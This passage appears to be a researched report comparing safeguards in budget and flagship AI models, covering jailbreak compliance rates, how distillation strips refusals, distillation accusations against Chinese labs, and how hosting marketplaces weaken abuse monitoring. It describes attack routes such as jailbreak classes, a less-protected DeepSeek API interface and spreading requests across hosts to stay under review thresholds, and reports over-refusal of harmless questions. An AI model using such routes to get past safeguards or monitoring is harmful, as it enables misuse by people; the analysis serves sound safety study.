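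Sonnet 5.5, the middle model in Anthropic's range, came closest to its flagship. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it beat the flagship on one test of coding agents and was the first Sonnet model with safeguards against hacking and distillation. Sonnet 5 already had some safeguards against hacking, so Sonnet 5.5 was probably the first Sonnet to get the stricter kind that Anthropic had kept for its best models.

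However, Sonnet 5.5 did not get the broader biology filters that Anthropic put on Opus 5.5. The two models scored almost the same on Anthropic's index of general ability (167.93 and 169.12), but Anthropic treated them differently because it judged that Sonnet 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5 at the skills needed to develop new biological weapons and struggled with long research tasks. The lighter filters make sense if that judgement is right, but if it is wrong, customers can get nearly the flagship's abilities with fewer restrictions on biology research.

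### When a new budget model is less safe than the old one

In spring 2025, Google reported that its budget model Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in automated tests of whether it followed the company's safety guidelines. It was 4.1% worse on text prompts and 9.6% worse on prompts with images. Google attributed some of the drop to false alarms in its tests. It also acknowledged that following users' instructions more closely can conflict with following safety policies on sensitive subjects.

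This comparison covers two versions of Flash, so it does not show whether Flash was less safe than Gemini Pro, Google's larger model. A company could report that both models had improved by 5% without revealing which was safer. Google also reported the size of the change but not how often either model failed, so the table of scores above leaves Google out. The same problem arises with the 2026 Flash and Pro models wherever Google reports only changes from the previous version.

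Haiku 4.5 also did slightly worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, on some tests. It responded safely to 99.38% of harmful requests, compared with 99.72% for Haiku 3.5, although the difference was not statistically significant. But Haiku 3.5 refused 4.26% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, including a parent's question about the warning signs of radicalisation, while Haiku 4.5 refused only 0.02%. Haiku 4.5 also did much better in long conversations, failing no more than 5% of the time in any category of risk, whereas Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some.

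There was a similar tradeoff in biology with GPT-5.6. Its three models responded safely to between 94.3% and 95.0% of the most dangerous requests, down slightly from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, but they answered between 97.8% and 98.9% of harmless requests, up from 91.7%.

In all three cases, the model became more willing to help and slightly less safe on some measure. This suggests that the commercial pressure on refusals has more to do with making the product useful than with saving money. The pressure also affects flagships, since Sol's biology refusals fell by about as much as Luna's.

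### Tests that leave out the small model

The companies often test their flagships more thoroughly than their budget models. For example, OpenAI used past ChatGPT conversations to predict how often GPT-5.6 would produce disallowed content in normal use, but only for Sol, the flagship. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested only versions of Sol. OpenAI also tested Sol's ability to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. When Sol failed to produce the most serious kind of attack, OpenAI concluded that the cheaper Terra and Luna would fail too.

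That last inference is reasonable because Terra and Luna did worse than Sol on simpler hacking tests. It would not be reasonable, however, to infer Luna's resistance to jailbreaks from Sol's, because the two models could have different weaknesses and Luna has one fewer layer of filtering.

Jailbreak resistance is the most important gap in the published comparisons. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against attackers who adapt over a long conversation, but its written summary covers only Sol, which did about as well as GPT-5.5. When OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable flagship, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol had behaved safely on 98.1% of ordinary hacking requests in the July tests. The close match between Luna and Sol in the table therefore does not show that they resist jailbreaks equally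 well.

When it launched Astra, OpenAI also began monitoring all of the model's work with outside tools for signs that the model itself is misbehaving, which it said takes significant computing power. This monitoring is easier to pay for on an expensive model, but Astra's greater abilities are also a good reason to start with that model.

Anthropic's tests of its small models have been lighter too. It gave Haiku 4.5 a shorter assessment of whether the model might act against its users' or developers' wishes, and did not examine the model's internal workings as it had with Sonnet 4.5. The tests also change between releases. Haiku 4.5 refused malicious coding requests 69.4% of the time on Anthropic's 2025 set of 49 requests, and 66.6% of the time on a set of 61 a year later. OpenAI ran the safety tests for its August update at the models' lowest reasoning settings, so those results may not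 be comparable with July's.

Anthropic based Haiku 5.5's biology rating only on automated tests, without the human experts and participants it uses for its most advanced models. This saves time and money, and the risk is small when a model is far below a rating threshold. The risk is greater near a threshold, because the rating decides which filters the model gets. If lighter testing underestimates what a budget model can do, the company could give it too little protection while following its own rules.

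## What happens to a teacher's safeguards in distillation

Companies often make their cheaper models by distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as routine and legitimate when a company uses its own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, in which a developer copies another company's model without permission.

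Distillation lets a developer acquire abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them independently, so the developer can charge less. But the student model gets few of the teacher's safeguards unless its developer deliberately passes them on, so a cheap distilled model may be easier to misuse than the expensive model it learned from.

### What a student can inherit

A distiller starts with an existing model as the student. It collects a set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and records the answers. It then adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to give the same answers. In response-based distillation, which uses only the text of the answers, the training tries to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the prompts:

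−log q(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer, and q(y | x) is the probability that the student would give that answer. The quantity is about 4.6 when this probability is 1%, and falls to about 0.7 if training raises the probability to 50%. A distiller with more access can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Outsiders often cannot do this, because many companies do not reveal those probabilities.

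In distillation, the student trains only on the prompts the distiller chose. If none of them asks for help with a weapon, the training doesn't teach the student to refuse such requests, even if the teacher would always refuse them. Refusals therefore transfer reliably only if the data includes harmful requests. A student can sometimes pick up a teacher's tendencies from unrelated data, especially if both models started from the same weights, but a developer cannot count on this.

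The teacher's classifiers, abuse monitoring and identity checks do not transfer to the student, because the student is trained only on the teacher's answers. If a classifier blocks a request, the distiller gets no answer to train on. This may keep some dangerous knowledge from the student, but it does not teach the student to refuse.

Most student models already refuse some requests before distillation starts. Training on harmless data can weaken these refusals, because it changes weights that the refusals depend on and includes no examples that would restore them. A student can therefore end up less safe than both its teacher and its own earlier version.

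According to Penligent, a security company, researchers at CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash in a July 2026 experiment to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The student got better at finance but did not measurably pick up the teacher's tendency to answer sensitive questions selectively. This may reassure customers who dislike Chinese censorship, but useful behaviour, such as refusing to help with weapons, could also fail to transfer.

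### DeepSeek's R1-distilled models

The first large test of this came when DeepSeek released, alongside R1, smaller models that it had made by training open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on about 800,000 examples. The first six had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1, so they were much cheaper to run. R1 was a poor model to learn refusals from because it was very easy to jailbreak.

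*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares the six students with the models it treats as their starting points. The researchers, who work for the telecoms company China Unicom, used a Chinese test covering subjects such as discrimination, violent content and violations of people's rights. The table shows how often, in percent, each model refused risky questions and how often it gave a harmful answer.

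| Student | Refused, before | Refused, after | Harmful, before | Harmful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 60.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 60.7 | 59.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 52.5 | 55.1 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

The students refused slightly less often on average (59.4% against 60.7%), but they gave fewer harmful answers (3.1% against 5.6%). When they did answer a risky question, the answer was usually harmless. On a separate multiple-choice test of recognising risky content, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.0%. All six students got worse at recognising discrimination, but the smallest Qwen model and the smaller Llama model improved overall. The researchers suggest that these two started with weak safety knowledge or little Chinese training, so the new data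 helped them.

Harmful answers became more common only in the 14B and 32B models. The percentages fit a set of 463 questions, which would mean that these models went from no harmful answers to six and four, respectively. However, the comparison may be wrong for these two models. China Unicom compared them with Qwen models that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and refuse requests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek built them from the raw versions of Qwen, which had not had that training. If so, the students never had the refusals they appear to have lost. The comparison is still useful to a customer choosing between the student and Alibaba's finished model, but it does not show what distillation did.

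The China Unicom test also included no jailbreaks and focused on content that Chinese rules restrict, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would help with weapons or hacking.

### The Huawei study

In January 2026, Li and colleagues at Huawei ran a much larger study, which took 4.6 million requests. They tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on five public sets of harmful prompts. Two of the sets included prompts that used a total of 56 known jailbreak techniques. The researchers then added their own attacks. A weaker class raised the average compliance rate by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and a stronger class by 35 to 41 points.

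Another AI model judged nine times whether each response was unsafe, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers ran the models on their own servers, so the results describe the weights alone, not any company's service.

The R1-distilled models were consistently less safe than the models they came from. The largest change was in Llama 3.1 70B. Under the weaker class of attack, its compliance rate on AdvBench, one of the five prompt sets, rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation. This class barely affected most models, so distillation had removed a protection that most models have.

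Some of the drop may be a difference between two versions of Llama, because the Huawei researchers compared DeepSeek's 70B student with Llama 3.1, while China Unicom lists Llama 3.3 as its starting point. The Huawei study also counted a response as unsafe if the model's reasoning was unsafe, even when the final answer was not, which counts against students that write out their reasoning. But this rule raised the unsafe-response rate of one Qwen model in reasoning mode only from 11.5% to 15.6%, so it probably explains little of a 50-point gap.

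The students built from Qwen3-8B and the raw Qwen2.5-32B resisted the weaker attacks better than their starting models did. For example, on SorryBench, another of the prompt sets, Qwen3-8B complied 16.1% of the time under one weaker attack, and its student complied 9.0% of the time. Under a stronger attack, both complied about 37% of the time.

The raw Qwen2.5-32B rarely refused requests, so training on R1's occasional refusals could only make it refuse more. This is only a partial explanation, because the 14B student also came from a raw model and hardly improved. The student built from Qwen3-8B learned from R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the US government's 2025 tests, so a better teacher may have helped.

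### Model size and family

The Huawei researchers did not find that smaller models had consistently weaker refusals. Such a pattern would have been a technical reason for cheap models to have weak safeguards, because small models are generally cheaper to run. Google's Gemma models got safer as they got larger, but the larger models in the gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and R1-distilled families were easier to attack. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest of the 32 models, ahead of the larger gpt-oss-120b. These results agree with the evidence from OpenAI's and Anthropic's budget models.

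A model's family mattered much more than its size. The researchers ranked the models by averaging each one's worst result on each of the five sets of prompts.

| Safest families | Most vulnerable families |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Seed-OSS (ByteDance) |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | DeepSeek-R1-Distilled |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | Mistral v0.3 (Mistral) |

Li and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect how much each company invested in safety. Investment may matter, but a developer's wealth is a poor predictor of how safe its models are. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is one of the richest technology companies in China, yet its Seed-OSS model was among the worst. The study does not seem to have favoured its sponsor, Huawei, whose openPangu model did worse than the older Llama 3.1 8B.

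Release date also mattered. Mistral's compliance rate fell by about 40 points between its September 2023 and December 2025 models, and newer Qwen and GLM models were also safer than older ones. Comparing a recent expensive model with an old cheap one could therefore show a safety gap due more to age than price.

The ranking covers only attacks made in a single message, and Cisco's researchers found gpt-oss-20b highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages.

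The researchers also attacked eight commercial models through their developers' services. On AdvBench, the attack worked on 0.2% of requests for GPT-5.2 and 1.2% for GPT-4o mini, an old budget model, compared with 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 83.9% for the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The rate for Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheap model from xAI, was 7.3%. The attack worked far better on Google's expensive flagship than on the budget models from OpenAI and xAI, so the rates again differed more between companies than between price tiers. They partly reflect which features each service offers to developers, since DeepSeek V3.2's rate was 59.6% through one interface and 93.5% through another.

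### Training a student on refusals

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher's refusals transfer to its students when a developer tries to transfer them, which could not be determined from the R1-distilled models. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three small open models on its answers. They then tested the students on 3,150 different harmful prompts in ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

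All three students got worse. The researchers then repeated the training with only o1-mini's simple refusals. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers at each stage.

| Student | Before distillation | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The small rise for Llama in the middle column could be due to chance, but repeated runs confirmed the rises for Gemma and Qwen. Larger students of 12 to 14 billion parameters also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

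About a third of o1-mini's answers were careful replies to borderline requests, such as questions about controversial history, rather than flat refusals. The researchers think the students learned to discuss dangerous subjects without learning the judgement that kept the teacher's answers safe. The last column supports this, because Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they had started once those answers were removed. But Gemma was still more than twice as likely to give an unsafe answer as before distillation, so the careful answers cannot be the only cause. A student trained only on flat refusals may also refuse more harmless questions, which a test of only harmful prompts would not detect.

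Distillation can also make a student less safe by helping it understand more requests, if its refusals do not improve at the same rate. Before distillation, Qwen often gave nonsensical and therefore harmless replies to prompts in Swahili. Distillation made it more fluent, and more of its replies became unsafe. Llama instead became slightly safer in Swahili and Javanese, although neither language was in the training data.

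### Training a student on harmless data

Most distillers want a model's skills rather than its refusals, so their data will be mostly harmless. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) studied how much distilling on such data damages safeguards in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. In each of three model families, they distilled a larger teacher model into a smaller student using 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the correct answers.

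The researchers trained one version of each student on plain text and another on the same text in chat format, which adds markers showing where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. They tested every student in chat format because that is how people use these models. The table shows compliance rates in percent on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Student | Prompt set | Before distillation | Trained on plain text | Trained in chat format |
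|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SorryBench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SorryBench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SorryBench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

Training in chat format made every student less safe on both tests, even though the data contained nothing harmful. Training on plain text did much less damage. Qwen's compliance rate barely changed on HarmBench and fell slightly on SorryBench. Llama was an exception, as plain text more than doubled its compliance rate on HarmBench.

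Other work has found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and is closely linked to refusal. The researchers also measured how far this direction moved during distillation, on a scale where 1 means no change. Gemma scored 0.99 after training on plain text and 0.53 after training in chat format. The distance between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction also halved in the chat version. This suggests that the student became worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, as well as learning a new style of answering.

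Developers still have a commercial reason to use chat format, because it gave the students higher scores for following instructions: about 29 to 30 points, compared with about 24 for plain text and 20 to 22 before distillation. A developer that checks only usefulness would choose the format that does more damage to refusals. Mixing the two formats equally gave Llama and Gemma most of the improvement in usefulness. This limited the damage to Llama but still raised Gemma's compliance rate on SorryBench to 38.9%.

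*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model: fine-tuning on written reasoning, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. The distilled models withstood 20% of adversarial harmful prompts, compared with 80% for the ordinary models. They also refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, up from 0.5%.

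However, the distilled models leaked personal information in 49.7% of attempts to extract it, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary models. Their answers were only slightly more toxic (20.3% compared with 17.7%), while fine-tuning raised toxicity to 41.9% and reinforcement learning to 31.4%. But stereotyped answers to neutral prompts roughly doubled with distillation.

The 60-point fall in the safety score is probably an overestimate of distillation's effect. At least one of the distilled models was DeepSeek's 1.5B student of R1, which China Unicom and Huawei also studied. Kini and colleagues compared this student with a general-purpose Qwen model, but China Unicom lists the student's starting point as a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which may have had weaker refusals to begin with.

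### Anthropic's charge against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies got around this by buying access through resellers.

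| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating computers, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic argued that models built through distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that US companies add. This is plausible because the distillation targets it listed are almost all skills, and none involves asking for help with weapons or cyberattacks. If the lists are complete, the companies' data contained few of Claude's refusals. Distillation could not have copied Claude's classifiers in any case.

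According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably so that its own models would learn to avoid those subjects. This suggests that a distiller can pass on restrictions when it wants to. DeepSeek could have collected examples of refusals to help with weapons in the same way.

Anthropic also made a stronger claim about the finished products, that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", but gave no measurements to support it. Tests by others have found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. These tests don't show that distillation was the cause, since a developer can add refusals after distillation or neglect them without distilling anything. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the accused companies' training methods are unknown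 and argues that the companies probably use reinforcement learning after distillation. DeepSeek rewarded safe answers during reinforcement learning when it trained R1, but this did not protect the model from jailbreaks.

Comparing Moonshot with DeepSeek does not support the idea that more distillation from Claude means weaker safeguards. Moonshot had over 20 times as many exchanges with Claude, yet in earlier comparisons its Kimi models did as well as or better than DeepSeek's on refusals. This is weak evidence, because the number of exchanges is not the number of tokens, and both companies may have used other teachers. A proper test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and compare their refusals. Only the accused companies have the data to do this for their own models.

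ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises a September disclosure that named seven companies and described one Alibaba operation with 151 million exchanges, over nine times the February total. Some companies reportedly sent their own customers' requests to Claude. Customers sometimes ask for harmful things, so the responses they collected could include some of Claude's refusals, unless the companies removed them to keep only useful answers.

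The US government backed the accusation the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies' summary focuses on lost technology and does not discuss how safe the resulting models are.

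The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so this can apply only to later versions. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b, which anyone may download, as one of Moonshot's teachers. That model was the safest in the Huawei study, so having a teacher with good refusals evidently did not protect Kimi K3.1 Pro from FAR.AI's attack.

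Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) states that companies have released distilled models without "proportionally robust safeguards", and gives Zhipu (Z.ai) as an example. The evidence on Z.ai is mixed, since GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious hacking requests but helped with every exploit task. If safeguards should match a model's abilities, Anthropic has a good case, but the mismatch would be just as dangerous if Z.ai had developed the hacking skills itself. Anthropic also said that early evidence suggested its new defences had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

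Critics mostly accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction online and notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of training on pirated books. The objection raises a fair question about who may train on whose work, but it is irrelevant to whether distilled models are safe. The article includes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

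Anthropic's interests are a better reason for caution. The accused companies are its competitors, and it used the February post to argue for chip export controls that it already supported. It said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and request details, but it did not publish the underlying data. The agencies' advisory makes the claim of distillation more credible but adds nothing about safeguards.

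### What a distiller has to add, and what it costs

A distiller that wants a safe student has to put harmful requests and good refusals into the training data, along with harmless requests that sound similar, so the student learns the difference. It also needs to test the student again after any later training, because even harmless data can undo the safety training. The refusals do not have to come from the teacher. An unauthorised distiller has good reason not to send a rival's model thousands of questions about weapons, since that kind of traffic gets accounts banned, but it could write refusals itself or collect them from an open model such as gpt-oss.

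The China Unicom experiment gives an idea of how much data safety retraining takes. Zhang, Lei and colleagues retrained DeepSeek's models on about 50,000 examples, roughly a sixteenth of the 800,000 that DeepSeek used for distillation. The training set combined safety data with reasoning examples that helped the models keep their skills. The six students' refusal rate on risky questions rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, and their rate of harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Both results were better than those of the comparison models.

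Collecting that much data is cheap. If each example is 1,000 tokens long, the distiller would need to buy 50 million tokens. These would cost $2,500 from a model that charges $50 per million output tokens, the highest price in the range given at the start. Staff to choose the examples and check the results would cost far more, but still little compared with developing a leading model.

Safety training may also reduce the student's ability. China Unicom's retraining lowered coding scores by 0.3 to 4.1 points, while results on mathematics and science ranged from a 3.1-point loss to a 5-point gain. In the o1-mini experiment, training on simple refusals lowered the students' scores on a mathematics test by 4 to 9 points. China Unicom included reasoning examples to prevent such losses, which may be why its models lost less. A few points can matter to a company that sells its model on benchmark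 scores, so these losses may discourage safety training more than the expense does.

Neither experiment shows how to make a student model withstand a determined attacker, because China Unicom used plain questions and the o1-mini experiment used a fixed set of prompts. Distillation also doesn't reduce the continuing costs of jailbreak testing, classifiers and abuse monitoring.

Distillation can make safeguards a larger share of a model's cost, which gives companies competing on price more reason to drop them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $100 million developing a model's abilities and $5 million on safeguards, so that safeguards are about 5% of the total. If distillation cuts the cost of the abilities to $20 million, the same safeguards make up 20% of the total, and dropping them saves proportionally more. Skipping only the refusal data would save almost nothing, so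 price pressure is a much better explanation for a lack of filters and jailbreak testing than for a distilled model that answers plainly harmful requests.

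## Abuse monitoring when many companies host the same model

A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model doesn't pay to train it, so an abuse filter or monitoring team would be a larger share of its costs than for a company that pays to distil a model. Its rivals also sell nearly the same product. If price competition leads companies to drop safeguards, the effect should be strongest among these hosts.

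### The market for DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released the August 2026 version of V4 Pro under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. The hosting company DeepInfra was selling access to it five days later, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Pro Pricing (0813)* (2026). By late 2026, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* listed 17 hosts, including DeepSeek itself.

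The page shows 21 standard listings, and some hosts have more than one because they sell the model at different speeds or priorities. Ten listings had a base output price of $3.96 per million tokens, probably DeepSeek's own price, and three of those ten had discounts of 5% to 81%. After discounts, output prices ranged from $0.75 to $5.94 and prices for new input from $0.11 to $1.98.

The table covers the five listings that handled the most OpenRouter traffic for this model. Prices are the averages customers paid per million tokens. Input prices are well below list prices because of the discount on repeated input. The last column gives the cost of a job with ten million input tokens and one million output tokens.

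| Share of traffic | Input price paid | Output price paid | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4% | $0.135 | $5.00 | $6.35 |
| 17.2% | $0.154 | $2.48 | $4.02 |
| 14.5% | $0.101 | $4.44 | $5.45 |
| 10.0% | $0.259 | $3.96 | $6.55 |
| 9.3% | $0.075 | $0.89 | $1.64 |

The cheapest listing charged about a quarter as much as the most popular one for the same job but handled less than half as much traffic, though its discount may have been too recent to attract many customers. The most popular listing was also the fastest, so many customers seem willing to pay for speed. Hosts therefore don't have to match the lowest price to attract customers, and some could probably afford to monitor for abuse.

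OpenRouter's routing rewards low prices more directly. By default, according to OpenRouter's *provider routing*, it sets aside hosts with recent outages, looks at the cheapest of the rest and picks one at random, with the odds weighted by the inverse square of the price. If two hosts charge p and q, the host charging p gets this share of the requests:

q² / (p² + q²)

A host that charges $1 gets 80% of the requests when its rival charges $2. If both charge the same and one raises its price by 10% to pay for safeguards, its share of requests falls from 50% to about 45%. A host with a reason to monitor its customers could accept that moderate loss.

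Customers can also ask for the cheapest host every time. OpenRouter says this option sorts hosts by price and includes discounted low-priority tiers, and suggests it in its routing guide for large batches of work with a cost limit. A host that charged slightly more than the cheapest would lose nearly all of this traffic. People who send scam messages in bulk have the same reason to choose this option as honest customers with large jobs.

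### Who watches the users

On a developer's own service, one company holds the accounts, sees the traffic and can change the model. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's tracing of the distillation accounts both depended on this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on misuse they detect. These reports show that the companies monitor their users, but not how much misuse they miss.

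DeepSeek and Moonshot also filter their own services. But when a customer buys V4 Pro from another host, DeepSeek receives no traffic and has no account to ban. The MIT licence does not require the host to add a filter or look for abuse, so any monitoring is the host's choice.

There is much less evidence about what hosts choose to do. Agarwal found that Together ran Kimi K3 without the filter that Moonshot applied on its own service. This single test covered one model at one host, and it doesn't show whether Together monitors accounts, because a host could answer every request immediately and still ban abusive customers later.

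Larger studies of hosts mostly do not measure abuse monitoring. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* lists "safety wrappers" among the features that vary between hosts, but it measures price, speed, context length and compatibility. OpenRouter's listings let buyers compare price, speed and uptime, but do not show whether a host screens requests or checks who its customers are.

Hosts that publish no abuse reports may still monitor for abuse. They have reasons to ban some customers, including payment fraud and legal risk, and they can close accounts without leaving a public trace. OpenAI and Anthropic get more public attention and have more to gain from showing that they act on misuse, so the difference in published reports may exaggerate the difference in monitoring.

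A marketplace makes abuse harder to detect even when every host monitors for it. If each host reviewed an account after five suspicious requests in a day, a user who sent twelve to one host would trigger a review. But if the marketplace spread those twelve evenly over four hosts, each would see three and none would review the account. A host may also see only the marketplace as its customer, not the person who sent the request. OpenRouter holds the users' accounts, so it is better placed than any single host to notice such a pattern.

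Privacy settings can limit hosts' ability to review past conversations. *OpenRouter plugin*, part of the documentation for Genkit, a toolkit for building AI applications, describes a setting that restricts requests to hosts that do not store them, though the default allows storage. Another setting restricts requests to hosts that retain no data at all. Hospitals and law firms have good reason to use these settings, but a host that retains nothing cannot search past conversations for misuse. It can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives.

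### Different protection at different access points

Safeguards can vary even within one company's service. In a study of attacks on commercial models, Li and colleagues sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to DeepSeek V3.2 through two beta interfaces of DeepSeek's API. One interface extends ordinary chat, and the other is for a more specialised use.

| Set of harmful requests | Answered through the chat interface | Answered through the specialised interface |
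|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.7% | 40.6% |
| XSTest | 0.0% | 53.5% |

AdvBench contains 520 requests, so the percentages correspond to 9 answers through one interface and 211 through the other. The difference can't be due to the developer or the model, which were the same for both. A likely reason is that refusal training consists mostly of conversations, so the model refuses less reliably when a request arrives in another form. Any filter DeepSeek ran evidently did not protect both interfaces equally.

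This makes a single compliance rate for a company hard to interpret. A tester who used only the chat interface would have found that DeepSeek V3.2 refused plain requests about as well as the US models in the study, which answered at most 2% of AdvBench requests without an attack, except for Grok at 2.5%. People who want to misuse a model will look for the weak interface. DeepSeek could have closed or filtered that interface without retraining the model, at little cost unless many paying customers relied on it.

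An access point can also be stricter than the model behind it. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models on biology research prompts and found that Anthropic's service refused far more than any other company's, after adjusting for task type and risk level. Almost all of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code, so the study attributes them to a layer between users and the model, not to the model's weights. If this is right, the same Claude model would refuse much less without that layer.

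*RefusalBench* also found that the company behind a model predicted how often it refused, but the company's country did not. This fits the differences between DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. The study warns against treating a high refusal rate as a sign of safety, because a service can refuse harmless research as well as dangerous requests. It recommends reporting how well refusals track the danger of the request. Otherwise, a host that wanted to look safe could get a good score by adding a crude filter that also blocks harmless requests.

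### Whether hosts run the model they advertise

So far, the comparison between hosts has assumed that they run the developer's weights unchanged. Hosts have a financial reason to change them, because a compressed model costs less to run. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way for outsiders to check. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the host and from the published weights, and then calculates:

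D = S(host, host) + S(reference, reference) − 2 × S(host, reference)

S is the average number of positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If the host runs the same model, answers from the two sources should be as similar to each other as answers from one source, so D should be close to zero. A large D means the host is probably running something different.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine hosts, covering four of Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. The test wrongly flags an unchanged model 5% of the time, so chance would explain only one or two of the 11. With ten answers per prompt, it catches a typical change about 77% of the time, so the true number may have been higher. Some hosts' versions differed more from the original than an entirely different language model would have. Each audit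 cost less than $1.

The researchers did not test refusals. They list compression, hidden watermarks in the text, further training and mistakes in running the model as possible causes. Further training is the most worrying for safeguards because the distillation experiments showed that even harmless data can weaken refusals. Price competition makes compression the most likely change, but a host can compress a model without affecting its refusals much. The results show that hosts often changed the product without making this clear to buyers, so it is harder to assume that a hosted model keeps its original refusal training.

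Developers have since started checking hosts themselves. Moonshot complained that the performance of its K2 model was "inconsistent across API vendors", and Kimi announced a public benchmark, focused on tool use, to help customers choose hosts on more than cost and speed. Moonshot then released a broader checking tool with K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives the scores of Moonshot's own service on tests of mathematics, reading text in images and understanding pictures, for users to compare with a host's results.

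None of those tests measures safeguards. A host could match Moonshot's scores without running a filter or banning anyone. Moonshot has a commercial reason to check accuracy, since customers who get bad answers from a careless host may blame Kimi. It could add harmful requests to the same tool at little extra cost, which would at least show whether a host's copy still refuses them.

Some customers can limit which hosts receive their requests. Genkit's documentation describes a setting that restricts OpenRouter requests to hosts that run the model at a chosen level of compression. The setting relies on hosts to report that level accurately.

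### Resold access to closed models

Closed models also have unofficial sellers, which buy access from companies such as OpenAI and Google and resell it to people who cannot get it directly or want to pay less. The developers' terms forbid this. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They found 17 by searching the code behind research papers, and at least one of them was used in 187 papers. They excluded OpenRouter because it discloses which hosts it uses.

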